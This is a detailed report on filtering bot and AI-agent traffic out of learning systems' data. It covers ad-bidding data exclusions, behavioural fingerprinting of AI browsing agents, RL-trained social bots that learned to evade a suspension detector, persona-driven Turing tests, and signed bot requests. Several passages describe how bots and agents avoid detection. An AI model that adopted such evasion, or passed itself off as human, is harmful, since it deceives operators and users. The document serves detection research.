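Advertisers can limit the damage by changing the feedback signal. Google's *Best practices for generating high-quality leads* recommends bidding for "qualified" or "converted" leads, which the advertiser confirms after checking the enquiry or closing a sale. The roofing company would report an enquiry as a success only after speaking to the homeowner. Google says that choosing these goals also automatically turns on filters designed for lead campaigns.

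Better signals are rarer and arrive later. Google suggests choosing an action that happened at least 15 times in the past 30 days and normally follows the click within a week. If a company gets 50 genuine enquiries a month and one in five qualifies, Smart Bidding would have only ten records to learn from. If the company's customers take three weeks to decide, Smart Bidding would also be slow to detect a change in demand.

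The advertiser can instead try to stop bots at the form. Google recommends reCAPTCHA, its own test for bots, and a confirmation email with a link that the visitor must click. But *Data Verification and Respondent Validity for a Web-Based Sexual Health Survey* describes a survey advertised on social media in which bots got past reCAPTCHA scores and honeypot questions, which people normally don't see but programs may answer. The survey rewarded its respondents, so bot operators had more reason to persist than they would with an ordinary enquiry form.

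### Data exclusions

If bad records have already reached Smart Bidding, an advertiser can exclude the affected period. *New data exclusion controls for Smart Bidding* (Shah, 2021) announced this tool for technical problems such as a broken tag or a website outage. The advertiser enters a start and an end, then chooses which campaigns and devices to cover. Smart Bidding stops using the clicks from that period and any conversions that followed from them, but those conversions remain visible in the advertiser's reports.

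Google's *About data exclusions* gives the example of an advertiser who has trouble uploading conversions from 15 to 18 October. The advertiser's customers typically take five days to convert, so a sale missing from the 15 October data may have come from a click on 10 October. If that click stayed in the data without its sale, Smart Bidding would treat it as a click that led to no sale. Google therefore advises excluding clicks from 10 to 18 October.

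Google recommends covering at least 90% of the affected clicks. It does not explain the figure, but a few customers always take much longer than the rest, and covering all their clicks could mean discarding weeks of sound data.

Bidding should begin to stabilise a few days after the advertiser applies an exclusion. If the problem affected a week or more of clicks, bidding may fluctuate for one or two *conversion cycles* (a cycle is the usual time between a click and a conversion), or roughly five to ten days in Google's example. Bids and spending may drop in the meantime, and Google suggests adjusting the targets to compensate. It also warns against using exclusions often or for long periods, because this can make bidding worse. It advises against removing an exclusion later, even if the advertiser has repaired the data.

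An exclusion keeps what the system learned before and after the fault, whereas OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o discarded a whole update. Records from after the fault are also easier to reuse here than at Cursor, because a homeowner's decision to enquire about a roof depends much less on what the company bid for the click than a Cursor user's reaction depends on the version of Composer they were using. But Google does not explain how it removes the influence of excluded clicks or how closely bids return to their earlier levels.

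### Excluding a period with bots

Google recommends data exclusions for tracking faults and does not mention bots, but its general description covers anything that makes the reported conversions incorrect, which would include a large number of fake leads. Excluding the period when a tag was broken loses little useful data, because the fault affects every customer. During a bot attack, however, real customers keep arriving and the tag records them correctly, so an exclusion by date discards their data along with the fake leads.

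The loss is acceptable if the attack is short. Suppose a company receives 20 genuine leads a day, and bots add 200 fake ones between 15 and 18 October. Excluding those four days removes all 200 fakes and 80 genuine leads. The exclusion may not need to start any earlier, because a bot can submit a form seconds after clicking. In that case, starting on 10 October would remove another 100 genuine leads for no benefit. If all the bots appeared to use desktop computers, the company could exclude only desktop clicks and keep the leads from phones. The tool cannot exclude clicks by browser or by the website that showed the ad, so the roofing company could exclude the quiz site alone only if that site had its own campaign.

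Excluding dates hardly helps when bots arrive steadily. Five fake leads a day for 90 days would add up to 450. If they were mixed with 1,800 genuine leads, excluding those 90 days would discard both and leave Smart Bidding without a quarter's data. Advertisers can retract individual conversions instead, but they first have to work out which visitors were bots.

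## Telling AI browsing agents from people by how they type, scroll and click

Advertisers can't retract fake leads, and shops can't leave agents' page views out of training, until they work out which visitors were programs. Some AI agents sign their requests under a scheme called Web Bot Auth, but signing is voluntary. To spot the others, a website has to rely on what its own pages can record.

A script in a web page can collect two kinds of fingerprint from a visitor. A *browser fingerprint* is a set of device and browser properties, such as screen size, installed fonts, time zone and number of processor cores. A *behavioural fingerprint* is the pattern of the visitor's typing, scrolling and mouse movement. *FP-Agent*, a study from the University of California, Davis (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, May 2026), measured how well each kind of fingerprint separates AI agents from people.

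### Seven agents and 56 students

The researchers tested OpenAI's Atlas browser and ChatGPT Agent, Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, Perplexity's Comet, Manus, and two open-source programs, Browser Use and Skyvern. ChatGPT Agent and Manus run on remote computers. The other five ran on the researchers' computers, as they would on a customer's computer.

Wang and colleagues built a website and gave each visitor a private copy at a random address, which kept unrelated crawlers out of the data. Each agent completed about 1,000 sessions, divided among three tasks: booking a flight from San Francisco to New York, putting three keyboards costing less than $50 in a shopping cart, and reading a forum thread and posting a summary. Fifty-six undergraduates did the same tasks on their own computers and contributed 546 sessions.

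The researchers reduced each session to 418 browser features and 50 behavioural ones. They trained a classifier on 80% of the sessions and tested it on the rest. It had to label the visitor in each test session as either a person or a specific one of the seven agents.

They scored the classifier by F1, which combines two measures. For Claude, *precision* is the share of sessions labelled "Claude" that really came from Claude, and *recall* is the share of Claude's sessions that the classifier labelled "Claude". Then

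F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A classifier with a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.6 has an F1 score of 0.72. A classifier scores 1 only if it makes no mistakes.

Across the seven agents and people, the classifier reached an F1 of 0.82 with browser features and 0.999 with behavioural features. It made roughly one mistake in 1,500 test sessions with behavioural features alone, and none when it used both sets.

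### Why browser fingerprints fall short

An agent that runs in an ordinary browser on someone's laptop exposes the laptop's properties to the website. On the researchers' Mac, sessions from Atlas, Claude and Browser Use shared a fingerprint. It appeared in every Atlas session and half of the Claude sessions, so the classifier did best by guessing Atlas whenever that fingerprint appeared, and it mislabelled those Claude sessions.

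Agents that run on remote computers are easier to recognise, because few customers have a machine like theirs. ChatGPT Agent always reported 13 processor cores and a single installed font, Calibri, while Manus reported no fonts.

The score of 0.82 is a poor guide to how well browser features separate agents from people, which is what a learning system needs, because the classifier's mistakes were confusions between agents. No student's fingerprint matched an agent's, but only because the students and agents used different computers. If a customer shops by hand and later lets Claude shop in the same browser, the two sessions may have the same fingerprint. Wang and colleagues warn against assuming that such overlap won't occur in practice.

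A French team had more success with browser properties. In *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026) tested a classifier for telling people, automation tools and six AI agents apart. It reached an F1 of 0.93 with browser fingerprints alone and 0.99 after they added network addresses and the settings a browser offers when it opens an encrypted connection. Some of the distinguishing properties were subtle, such as how the browser responded when the page queried its permissions.

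People and locally run agents shared machines in this test, which removes part of the objection to Wang and colleagues' figures. But all the human visits came from only two machines, both running Linux, so a classifier could learn the peculiarities of those two without learning much about people's computers in general. Fayolle and colleagues also found that agents on a user's own machine were much harder to identify than remote ones, because they have the user's network address and often the same encryption settings.

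### Typing, scrolling and mouse movement

Agents differ from people most clearly in how they type. The table shows Wang and colleagues' averages for the agents that press keys one at a time.

| | Gap between keys | Time each key stays down |
|---|---|---|
| People | 120 ms | 97 ms |
| Skyvern | 9.5 ms | 11.3 ms |
| Browser Use | 5.3 ms | 10.2 ms |
| Manus | 1.4 ms | 52.9 ms |
| Claude, when told to type | 0.6 ms | 0.9 ms |

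At these speeds, a person takes about two seconds to type a ten-letter word, and Claude takes about 15 milliseconds. People's timing also varies far more than Claude's from one key to the next. People often press a key before releasing the previous one, but the classifier had no feature that measured this.

The other agents hardly type. ChatGPT Agent, Atlas and Comet paste the whole text into a field. ChatGPT Agent pressed Ctrl+V even when its browser identified the computer as a Mac, where the shortcut is Command+V. Claude normally fills in a field without pressing any keys. In the forum task, the researchers asked every agent to type its reply instead of pasting it, and only Claude changed its method, so one sentence from a user can change an agent's behavioural fingerprint.

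Correcting mistakes was a weak clue, because Manus and Skyvern pressed the delete key about as often as people did, though for different reasons. Manus pressed it before filling in a field, and Skyvern repeatedly typed text, deleted it and typed something equivalent.

When agents scroll, the page moves in jumps. Skyvern and Manus tend to go straight to the button or field they need, probably because they locate it in the page's code. Claude, Comet and Atlas scroll in several short bursts, as a program would if it processed one screenful at a time. People generally scroll for longer and less evenly, although on average ChatGPT Agent scrolled further and for longer than the students did. Every agent's mouse pointer appeared at the spot it clicked, without the curved trail that a person's pointer leaves between clicks.

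### What the signals come from

These traces seem to come mostly from the software that operates the browser. In *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026) recorded 1,025 sessions in which Claude controlled Chrome through Playwright, a widely used automation tool. They could recognise the agent from two measurements, the rate at which the page registered mouse movements and the variation in how long clicks lasted. They had expected to rely on the agent's rhythm, with pauses while the language model generates a response and then a burst of actions, but they still found all the agent sessions after dropping every feature designed to capture it.

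A detector built on such features recognises a way of operating a browser, so it may miss an agent that operates one differently. In *Whose Agent Are You?*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) ran six agents 30 times each on a test site and compared them with 30 people. Behaviour alone identified every session, as it nearly did for Wang and colleagues. But Kang and Jeong's ChatGPT and Claude agents entered text one character at a time and moved the mouse between clicks, while Wang and colleagues' ChatGPT Agent pasted its text and none of their agents left a mouse trail. The two teams tested different products or versions under the same brand names, and a detector trained on one set might not recognise the other.

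Many older detectors also can only choose between "human" and "bot". Choudhary and colleagues trained four such detectors on people and conventional bots, then tested them on the agent sessions. Three classified between 30% and 39% of these sessions as human, and the fourth classified them all as bots. When the researchers trained new detectors with "agent" as a third category, those detectors missed none of the agent sessions.

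The comparison probably overstates how well the new detectors work, because the conventional bots were simulated and the human data came from people solving visual puzzles, who move the mouse more than people reading an article do. Agent detection did still work when the researchers removed features tied to particular tasks, such as typing speed. A third category for agents is useful to a learning system in any case, because an operator may want to discard a scraper's whole session but keep the purchase at the end of an agent's.

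### How far to trust the scores

Wang and colleagues' test set contained only about 109 human sessions. Even if a detector flags none of them, its true false alarm rate could be as high as 2.7%, because a detector with that rate would still have a 5% chance of flagging none of 109 independent sessions. The real uncertainty is larger because each student contributed several sessions, so the sessions were not independent. The researchers also do not mention keeping each student's sessions together when they divided the data. If they did not, most of the students in the test set also had sessions in the training set. All the students were undergraduates at one university, and they may type faster than the public and more like one another.

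The tasks were also the same in training and testing. When the researchers trained the classifier on two tasks and tested it on the third, its F1 with behavioural features fell from 0.999 to between 0.63 and 0.80, depending on the task they left out. Adding browser features raised it to at least 0.93. However, the agents used the same computers for all three tasks, so the classifier could recognise machines from its training data. On a real website, the tasks and most of the machines would be new.

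The classifier can also choose only among the kinds of visitor it was trained on, so it has to label an eighth agent as one of the seven or as a person. This would not matter much to an operator who only wants to exclude agents, provided the new agent resembles one of the seven more than a person.

Wang and colleagues also compared their classifier with Cloudflare's free bot controls by switching the controls on and sending all seven agents to the site. Cloudflare blocked only Manus, which is in its directory of bots that identify themselves, and the other six completed their tasks. For Claude and Comet, it blocked some requests from the companies' servers but not the browser on the user's machine. The researchers' classifier recognised all seven, but they had trained it on these agents at this website, and it could examine whole sessions, while Cloudflare had to decide during the visit.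 They did not test Cloudflare's paid service. Their result shows that a site owner who turns on the free controls will still record many agent sessions as ordinary visits.

None of the seven agents was set up to avoid detection. *Are Web Agents Still Detectable?* (Nilforushan, Sugiura and colleagues, November 2026), a stress test, found that an agent built to look human passed 89% of page-access checks. Operators should therefore not expect near-perfect detection to last, and they need to know how a less accurate detector would affect their training data.

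### What detection errors do to the training data

Suppose a website records 100,000 sessions, 20,000 of them by agents. Its detector wrongly flags 1% of the human sessions, or 800, and the operator trains only on sessions that weren't flagged. The share of agent sessions in the training data then depends heavily on how many the detector catches.

| | Detector catches 95% of agents | Detector catches 50% of agents |
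|---|---|---|
| Human sessions kept | 79,200 | 79,200 |
| Agent sessions kept | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Agents' share of the kept data | 1.2% | 11.2% |
| Share of all sessions flagged | 19.8% | 10.8% |

In general, if agents make up a share a of all sessions, the detector catches a share r of them, and it wrongly flags a share f of people, agents' share of the kept data is

a(1 − r) / [a(1 − r) + (1 − a)(1 − f)]

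The wrongly flagged people barely affect this result. If the detector flagged no people, the shares would be 1.2% and 11.1%. To keep agents out of training, the operator mainly needs a detector that misses few of them.

An operator could easily miss a drop in the detector's catch rate from 95% to 50%. Agents change with each update, and ChatGPT Agent's browser fingerprint changed while Wang and colleagues were collecting data. The share of flagged sessions would fall from 19.8% to 10.8%, which would look as if fewer agents were visiting. If the operator still believed the detector caught 95% of agents, it would estimate that they made about 10% of visits and only 0.6% of the kept data, when their true share of the kept data would be 11.2%. An operator can guard against this by regularly sending current agents to its own site and counting how many the detector catches.

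Agents' share of the data can also be larger than their share of sessions, because agents may do more in each session. Suppose an agent opens 40 product pages per visit and a person opens eight. If the shop learns from page views, agents supply 5.9% of the views left after filtering when the detector catches 95% of agents, and 38.7% when it catches half.

The agent sessions that a detector misses are unlikely to be a random sample. If one product accounts for 1,000 of 20,000 agent sessions, a detector could miss all of those, catch all the others, and still score 95%. The agent sessions left in the data would then all come from that product. If it tends to pick the first item in a list, or the one with the most reviews, the system would learn this habit as if it were the preference of 1,000 customers.

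User-level filtering, which Meta's researchers tried on chatbot feedback, can reduce random errors here too. Suppose the operator excludes an account if the detector flags at least two of its three latest sessions. If errors were independent, this rule would exclude 99.3% of accounts that agents always use and 0.03% of those that people always use, compared with 95% and 1% for a single session. The rule doesn't correct errors that recur. If the detector misses an agent because of how the agent operates the browser, it will probably miss all three sessions, and it will probably flag all three sessions of a person whose ordinary way of using a computer looks automated.

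### People who look like agents

Some people regularly use software that leaves the kinds of traces that set agents apart in the experiments. A password manager fills in a form without a key press, and dictation software can enter a sentence all at once. Someone who cannot hold a mouse may use voice commands or a switch to activate a button, and the page may register a click with no pointer movement before it. Screen readers, which read pages aloud to blind users, also let people jump from heading to heading. Wang and colleagues did not test users of assistive software as a group, so their results don't show how often the classifier would flag them.

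An overall error rate can hide a much higher rate for such a group. Suppose 500 of the 80,000 people in the example use software of this kind, and the detector wrongly flags 400 of them along with 400 of the other 79,500. It still flags 1% of people overall, but it removes 80% of that group's sessions and 0.5% of everyone else's. A shop that trains on the remaining sessions learns very little about which pages work well with a screen reader. If its model then ranks pages that are hard to use with one highly, some of these customers may leave, and the next round of training data will contain even fewer of their sessions.

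Website owners have had this problem with CAPTCHAs, which ask visitors to read distorted letters or solve a puzzle. W3C's *Introduction to "Inaccessibility of CAPTCHA"*, which presents a 2005 note by the web standards body, warned that most tests designed to block robots also blocked people who were blind or deaf or had a cognitive disability such as dyslexia.

Fingerprinting causes similar errors for people who protect their privacy. *FP-Inconsistent* (2024), a detector that looks for contradictions between browser properties, wrongly flagged a small share of real users, and in tests some privacy tools could trigger such mistakes. Its developers suggest giving suspicious visitors a CAPTCHA instead of blocking them. That helps most people, but it adds an obstacle for those who find CAPTCHAs hardest.

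Even when a detector correctly identifies an agent, the operator can lose data about a real person by discarding the session. Researchers have begun testing AI agents as aids for people who have difficulty seeing a page or operating it by hand. If a woman with low vision has an agent buy her a winter coat, an operator who discards every agent session learns nothing from the purchase about what she wants.

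### Serving a session without learning from it

A website can decide separately whether to let a visitor in and whether to train on the record of the visit. It can show a suspected agent the page, take its order and record the visit, then leave that record out when it trains the system. If the suspected agent is actually a person, leaving out the record has no immediate effect on them, whereas blocking them stops them from buying a coat or booking a doctor's appointment.

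Most detectors produce a score, and the operator chooses the threshold above which a session counts as automated. The operator might block only visitors who are almost certainly harmful bots, but can use a lower threshold to exclude sessions from training. Suppose the lower threshold catches 99% of the agents in the earlier example but also flags 10% of the people. Blocking every flagged session would be unacceptable because it would turn away 8,000 customers. Excluding those sessions only from training would leave 72,000 human sessions and 200 agent sessions, so agents would make up less than 0.3% of the data.

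A stricter threshold removes more agents, but also more of the people whose behaviour looks automated, so it can replace contamination by agents with a gap in the human data. Losing a tenth of the human sessions would do little harm if the excluded people resembled everyone else, because the margin of error of an average would grow by only about 5%. An operator can check whether they do by comparing flagged and unflagged sessions from customers it knows to be people, such as those who have visited its physical shops. If the two groups want different things, the filter is distorting what the system learns. Giving extra weight to the remaining sessions of an under-represented group could partly correct this, but a website usually cannot tell who uses a screen reader, and many people would not want it to.

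An operator also has more time to identify bots when it is choosing training data than when it is controlling access. Access decisions come near the start of a visit, when the website has little behaviour to go on. In Kang and colleagues' study, a classifier that used all the evidence reached an F1 of just over 0.6 after a visitor's first three requests. Wang and colleagues found that their scores stopped improving after about one minute with both kinds of fingerprint, and after about three minutes with behaviour alone. An operator that trains overnight can use the whole session to judge each visitor.

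If a new detector finds an agent in last month's data that nobody had recognised, the operator can rescore the old sessions, provided it stored the timing of their key presses and mouse movements. That record is sensitive because it could also help identify people. Kang and colleagues cite a study of more than 150,000 users whose browsing habits were distinctive and changed only slowly over months. Storing only the detector's score would protect visitors better, but the operator could not then apply a new detector to old sessions.

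Serving suspected agents the usual pages also makes detection harder for their owners to notice. The owner of a blocked bot knows at once that the website has detected it and can try something else. If the page loads as usual, the owner can't easily tell whether the visit will count in training. Excluding agents works only if it covers everything the system learns from. If a shop removes agents from its ranking model's data but still counts their clicks in a "most popular" list, they still influence what people see and click.

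Sessions in which an agent draws up a shortlist and a person then takes over are harder to classify. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, each session had either an agent or a person throughout, so their results do not show how well a classifier would find the point where the person took over. An operator could score each minute separately and learn only from the minutes that look human, but a minute contains less evidence than a whole session, so the classifier would make more mistakes.

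All these methods require running a script in the visitor's browser. The three conventional crawlers that Kang and colleagues tested did not run the script, so they left no behavioural record, although their network traffic made them easy to recognise. The operator of a chatbot that receives messages through another company's app may get no data on keystrokes or mouse movements, and would then have to judge from the text.

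## Recognising bots in conversation: an experiment with bots that adapt

An operator usually knows when its users sent their messages as well as what they wrote. The operator of a social network also knows whom each account follows. In *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots*, La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues (2026) compared how well people and automatic detectors recognised bots on a social network after the bots had learned to avoid detection. These bots posted, liked and followed but did not hold conversations, so the evidence about dialogue comes from other experiments.

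### A social network with 80 bots

The data came from a five-day experiment on DartPost, a social network built for research. The experimenters recruited 225 people in the United States and asked them to use the site for at least half an hour a day. Only 86 were active, 32 of them every day. They shared the site with 80 bots in four campaigns of 20. Each campaign promoted one view, such as support for a 2% tax on fortunes above $50 million.

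One program controlled all the bots in a campaign. At each step it could make a bot follow someone, like a post, post a positive or negative message, or do nothing. The experimenters had trained the program by reinforcement learning on a simulated network. It received a reward when people followed its bots or moved towards the view they promoted, and a penalty when a detector called RFS suspended one of its accounts. RFS examined features such as how often an account posted and how fast it gained followers. A bot that posted constantly might spread its message quickly but lose its account, so the program had an incentive to find a posting rate that avoided suspension. Each campaign started with five active accounts and 15 in reserve to replace any that RFS suspended.

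At the end of each day, participants listed the accounts they suspected of being bots. Correct reports could earn them a bonus, but nobody told them which reports were correct.

### People, detectors and combinations of the two

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People, counting an account as a bot after one report | 58.4% |
| People, with each report weighted by the reporter's skill | 64.5% |
| Existing detectors | 38.5% to 55.8% |
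| Detectors retrained on data from the experiment | 60.5% to 71.9% |
| Best combination of retrained detectors | 77.7% |
| Best combination of retrained detectors and people | 79.5% |

La Gatta and colleagues write that they judged people's performance on all 305 accounts, but their figures fit only a smaller set of about 160. Roughly half of those were bots, so guessing would score about 50%.

The 64.5% overstates the participants' performance, because the researchers measured each reporter's skill on the same accounts they then used for the test. A platform would have to measure it beforehand, for instance on accounts it had already investigated. The participants also never reported 228 of the 305 accounts, and 38 of those were bots.

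The best combination was a weighted average of the detectors' probabilities and the participants' reports. Including the reports raised accuracy by only 1.8 points, about three accounts in 160, so most of the improvement over the existing detectors came from retraining and combining them.

La Gatta and colleagues argue that people and detectors identify different bots, since before retraining their labels matched on only 46% to 55% of accounts. This is weak evidence because a detector that guesses will match anyone's labels about half the time, and these detectors did little better than guessing.

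People did not improve with practice. They made only five reports on the first day, all wrong, and their performance stayed roughly level from the second day to the fifth. Feedback might have helped, but the experiment did not test it. Participants who liked or followed bots more often were better at identifying them. The researchers take this as a sign that people learn from interacting with bots. If so, one would expect some improvement over the five days. Perhaps those participants came across more bots to report.

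### Why the detectors lost accuracy

RFS and a second detector, BotBuster, had done much better on the collections of older bots that the researchers used to train them.

| Detector and training collection | Accuracy on that collection | Accuracy in the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| BotBuster, Twibot-20 | 81.9% | 55.8% |
| BotBuster, Cresci-2017 | 97.1% | 51.9% |
| BotBuster, Caverlee-2011 | 89.9% | 42.9% |
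| RFS, Twibot-20 | 74.6% | 47.4% |
| RFS, Cresci-2017 | 95.7% | 38.5% |
| RFS, Caverlee-2011 | 86.0% | 51.3% |

A detector trained on bots with fixed behaviour learns how that behaviour differs from people's. Suppose the bots in its training data posted more than 50 times a day and the people fewer than 20. A rule that flags any account with more than 30 posts a day would work perfectly on them. But a bot that loses reward whenever the rule catches it will learn to post 25 times a day. The rule then misses every such bot and flags only unusually talkative people, so the detector's accuracy can fall below 50%.

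Adaptation was probably not the only cause, though. The site, the topics and the participants were all new to the detectors, and one of the training collections included several languages, whereas the experiment was in English. BotBuster's accuracy fell about as much as RFS's, even though the bots had trained only against RFS. The experiment had no group of bots with fixed behaviour on DartPost, so it could not separate the effect of adaptation from that of the new setting.

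After being retrained on accounts from the experiment, RFS reached 71.9%, so the bots had changed their habits but could still be distinguished from people. However, the retraining required correctly labelled accounts from the same campaigns, which a platform would not have when a campaign began. The bots' owner could also then train the bots against the new version of RFS.

### Turing tests

In a standard Turing test, a judge exchanges messages with a person and a machine at the same time, then decides which is human. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) ran 1,023 games of up to five minutes with 126 students and 158 online workers. Judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human in 73% of games when a few lines of instructions told it to write like an introverted young person who used slang and knew internet culture, and in 36% when it was told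 only to seem human. They picked ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, in 23%.

In a repeat with longer, 15-minute games, GPT-5 with the same persona still won 59%, and judges who exchanged more messages were no more accurate. Neither knowledge of language models nor frequent use of chatbots reliably helped. Judges did best when they typed something bizarre or told their partner to ignore its instructions. A chatbot could test its users the same way, but few would like it.

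Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected a model to do worse in Finnish, which is much rarer than English in training data. Of the 36 people who tried to tell ChatGPT 5.2 from a human, 47% identified the human correctly, 44% chose wrongly and 8% were undecided. Judges often took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a person, but they were wrong more often than right when they did.

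An earlier experiment had the opposite result. In *A Rigorous Turing Test*, Temtsin (2025) reported that only one participant mistook a GPT-4-era model for a person when the game had no time limit, and suggested that models had succeeded in other experiments because the time limits were short. The Finnish games had no time limit either, and some lasted more than an hour and a half, so newer models and better instructions are a more likely explanation than time pressure.

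Unlike most people chatting online, all these judges knew that one of their partners was a machine. In *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*, Yan, Jin and colleagues (2026) put 786 people into small text chats to work on a task, without telling them that some teammates might be AI agents. Afterwards, participants labelled 32% of the AI teammates as AI, but also 28% of the human ones. They were suspicious of quick, fluent or scripted-sounding replies, but these traits had little to do with whether a teammate was human.

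A classifier that used wording and response times was highly accurate at telling bots from people in these chats, so an operator with only text and timing can still learn something about its users. But the classifier had to recognise only the agents in this experiment, and a bot's owner can change its wording or delay its replies. Jones and Bergen delayed the replies in their experiment, making each model wait longer before sending a longer message.

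### Recognising a model family and recognising any machine

An operator could also have a language model judge whether a partner is a machine. Some studies that seem to test this instead test whether a model can tell which family of models wrote a text. In *Agent-to-Agent Theory of Mind*, Choi, Li and colleagues (2025) gave models from five families, including GPT, Claude and Llama, answers written by other models and asked them to choose the right family from a list of the five, so guessing would score 20%. Many models recognised more than 90% of the answers from their own family. For other families, accuracy was 33.8% when the model that wrote the answer was released before the judge's training data ended, and 14.9% when it was released later.

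The high scores for a model's own family may partly reflect a tendency to name that family. On mathematical solutions, the GPT models' F1 score for recognising GPT was only 0.37. If the five families were equally common, a judge that always answered "GPT" would identify every GPT text but have an F1 score of 0.33.

*Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents* (Mitropolsky, Neumarker and colleagues, 2026) made the task interactive by having a model question a partner that was either a copy of itself or a different model imitating it. In one published game, Claude Opus 4.6 mistook Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was imitating Claude, for another Claude. No judge in either study had to decide whether its partner was a person. A model that recognises its own family could help its operator find bots that run on that model, but a bot's owner can switch to a different model.

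*Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 557 pairs of conversations from Jones and Bergen's games. In each pair, one conversation was with a person and the other with a machine, and the judge had to identify the one with the person. The table gives accuracy for all pairs and for some of the machines.

| Judge | All pairs | Models without a persona | Models with a persona | ELIZA |
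|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTZero, a detector of AI-written text | 89% | High | About as high | 59% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78% | 96% | 59% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 93% | 58% | 100% |
| The people who played the games | 55% | 69% | 40% | Not reported separately |

The persona misled the language models as well as the people. It hardly affected GPTZero, because GPTZero classifies text by how predictable the words are to a language model. But ELIZA does not write like a language model, and GPTZero often classified it as a person, although both language models recognised it as a bot every time. GPTZero can therefore recognise families of language models that it was not asked to name, but it can't be relied on to recognise every kind of machine.

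An operator should also expect lower scores than these. A judge who sees two conversations and knows that exactly one is with a person can pick the more human of the two. An operator has to judge each conversation on its own, and GPTZero's accuracy on single conversations was 77%. The best judges were also newer than the models they judged, whereas an operator may face bots that run on a model newer than its detector.

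Less capable models are poor at telling people from bots. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!*, Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues (2026) had people and small open models chat in groups of four and then say who was human. The 17 people were 72% accurate and the models 47%, mainly because the models called too many of their partners human.

### Weighting conversations by the probability that the partner is human

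A verdict that is right three times in four is too unreliable for deleting records, but an operator can still use it to weight each conversation by the estimated probability that the partner is human. In training, a conversation with a weight of 0.2 then changes the model's parameters a fifth as much as one with a weight of 1.

This depends on whether the probabilities are *well calibrated*, meaning that they match the true proportions. If a detector is well calibrated, about 90% of the conversations it scores at 0.9 are with people, as are about 20% of those it scores at 0.2.

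Suppose a chatbot has 1,000 conversations, each ending in a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Of these, 760 are with people, who approve half the time, and 240 are with bots, which always approve. The detector scores 800 conversations at 0.9 and 200 at 0.2.

| | Calibrated detector | Miscalibrated detector |
|---|---|---|
| Scored 0.9 | 720 people, 80 bots | 580 people, 220 bots |
| Scored 0.2 | 40 people, 160 bots | 180 people, 20 bots |
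| Approval without weights | 62% | 62% |
| Approval with weights | 56.8% | 63.3% |
| True approval among people | 50% | 50% |

With the calibrated detector, the 0.9 group contains 360 thumbs-ups from people and 80 from bots, and the 0.2 group contains 20 and 160. Weighted approval is

[0.9 × (360 + 80) + 0.2 × (20 + 160)] / [0.9 × 800 + 0.2 × 200] = 432 / 760 = 56.8%

Weighting removes somewhat less than half of the error. With the miscalibrated detector, the same calculation gives 481 / 760 = 63.3%, which is worse than using no weights. A detector could fail like this if it treated slang as a sign of a person, giving high scores to bots with a persona like GPT-4.5's and low scores to people who write formally.

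Poor calibration does not always make the average worse. If the first detector had scored its two groups at 0.99 and 0.1, it would have been overconfident, but weighted approval would have been 55.9%, slightly closer to the truth. The operator would, however, misjudge how much contamination remained. If each conversation has a probability p of being with a person, bots' expected share of the total weight is

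Σ p(1 − p) / Σ p

For the calibrated detector this gives 13.7%, which is correct. For the overconfident one it gives 3%, when the true share is 12%.

Calibrated probabilities also allow an operator to correct the average instead of just reducing the error. In the example, approval is 55% in the 0.9 group and 90% in the 0.2 group. If people approve at the same rate h in both groups, and bots at the same rate b, then

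0.9h + 0.1b = 0.55
0.2h + 0.8b = 0.90

The solution is h = 50% and b = 100%, the true values. With the miscalibrated detector's scores, the same method would estimate people's approval at 65%. The method also fails if people in the two groups want different things, as people who write formally and people who use slang may well do.

A calibrated detector may still be of little use if it rarely separates bots from people, as the reports on DartPost show. Bots made up 17% of the accounts that nobody had reported, 47% of those with one report, 63% with two and 86% with four. If an operator weighted each of these accounts by the share of people in its group, the weights would be perfectly calibrated for this data. But bots' share of the total weight would fall only from 25% to 21%, because more than half of the bots had no reports and would keep a weight of 0.83.

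To check calibration, an operator needs some accounts whose status it knows, such as its own test bots and customers it has met in person. It can then compare the scores in each range with the share of those accounts that actually belong to people, and repeat the check as bots change. The detector's own confidence cannot replace these known accounts. La Gatta and colleagues retrained detectors, originally trained on Twibot-20, each day on accounts the detectors had confidently labelled as bots, which changed F1 scores by between −6.8% and +2.9%. Retraining on participants' reports instead lowered one detector's score on the second and third days but raised it by 20% on the fourth.

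### Holding a conversation back

An operator that does not need to learn from a conversation immediately can store it until the account has more history. Suppose half of all accounts are bots, and a detector judges 77% of single conversations correctly, for people and bots alike. After one verdict of "human", the probability that the account belongs to a person is 77%. After three such verdicts in a row, it is

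0.77³ / (0.77³ + 0.23³) = 97%

The operator could then release all three conversations for training at nearly full weight. Like user-level filtering, this works only if the errors are fairly independent, but a detector that misses a persona once will probably miss it again. More of the same kind of text may therefore add little, and Hager and colleagues found no steady improvement with longer conversations. Waiting for different evidence, such as weeks of activity times or reports from other users, should help more.

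Waiting works better for a chatbot that learns facts or preferences from its users than for Composer, which needs reactions to its current version. Waiting gives little protection against bots that first build up a good history.

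## Asking bots to identify themselves: signed requests and proof of personhood

With every detector described so far, an operator has to guess whether a visitor is a bot from typing, wording or timing, and the error rate changes whenever bots change. The operator could guess less often if bots proved which service they belonged to, or if people proved they were human. *Web Bot Auth* lets a bot sign the requests it sends to a website. *Personhood credentials* let someone prove that they are human without giving their name.

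### How a signed request works

Browsers and bots normally introduce themselves with a *user-agent string*, a line of text that names the program. Any program can copy another's line. Internet addresses are harder to fake, but cloud companies rent the same addresses to one customer after another, so a list of a bot's addresses soon goes out of date. A digital signature avoids both problems. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, set out the current draft of Web Bot Auth, which works in three steps:

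1. The agent's operator creates two mathematically linked keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key, usually at a fixed location on its own web domain.
2. For each request, the agent uses the private key to compute a signature over selected parts of the request. These include the domain of the website it is visiting and the location of the public key. The agent also states when it signed, when the signature expires and which key it used.
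3. The website fetches the public key and checks that the signature matches the request. It keeps a copy of the key, so it can check later requests without fetching it again.

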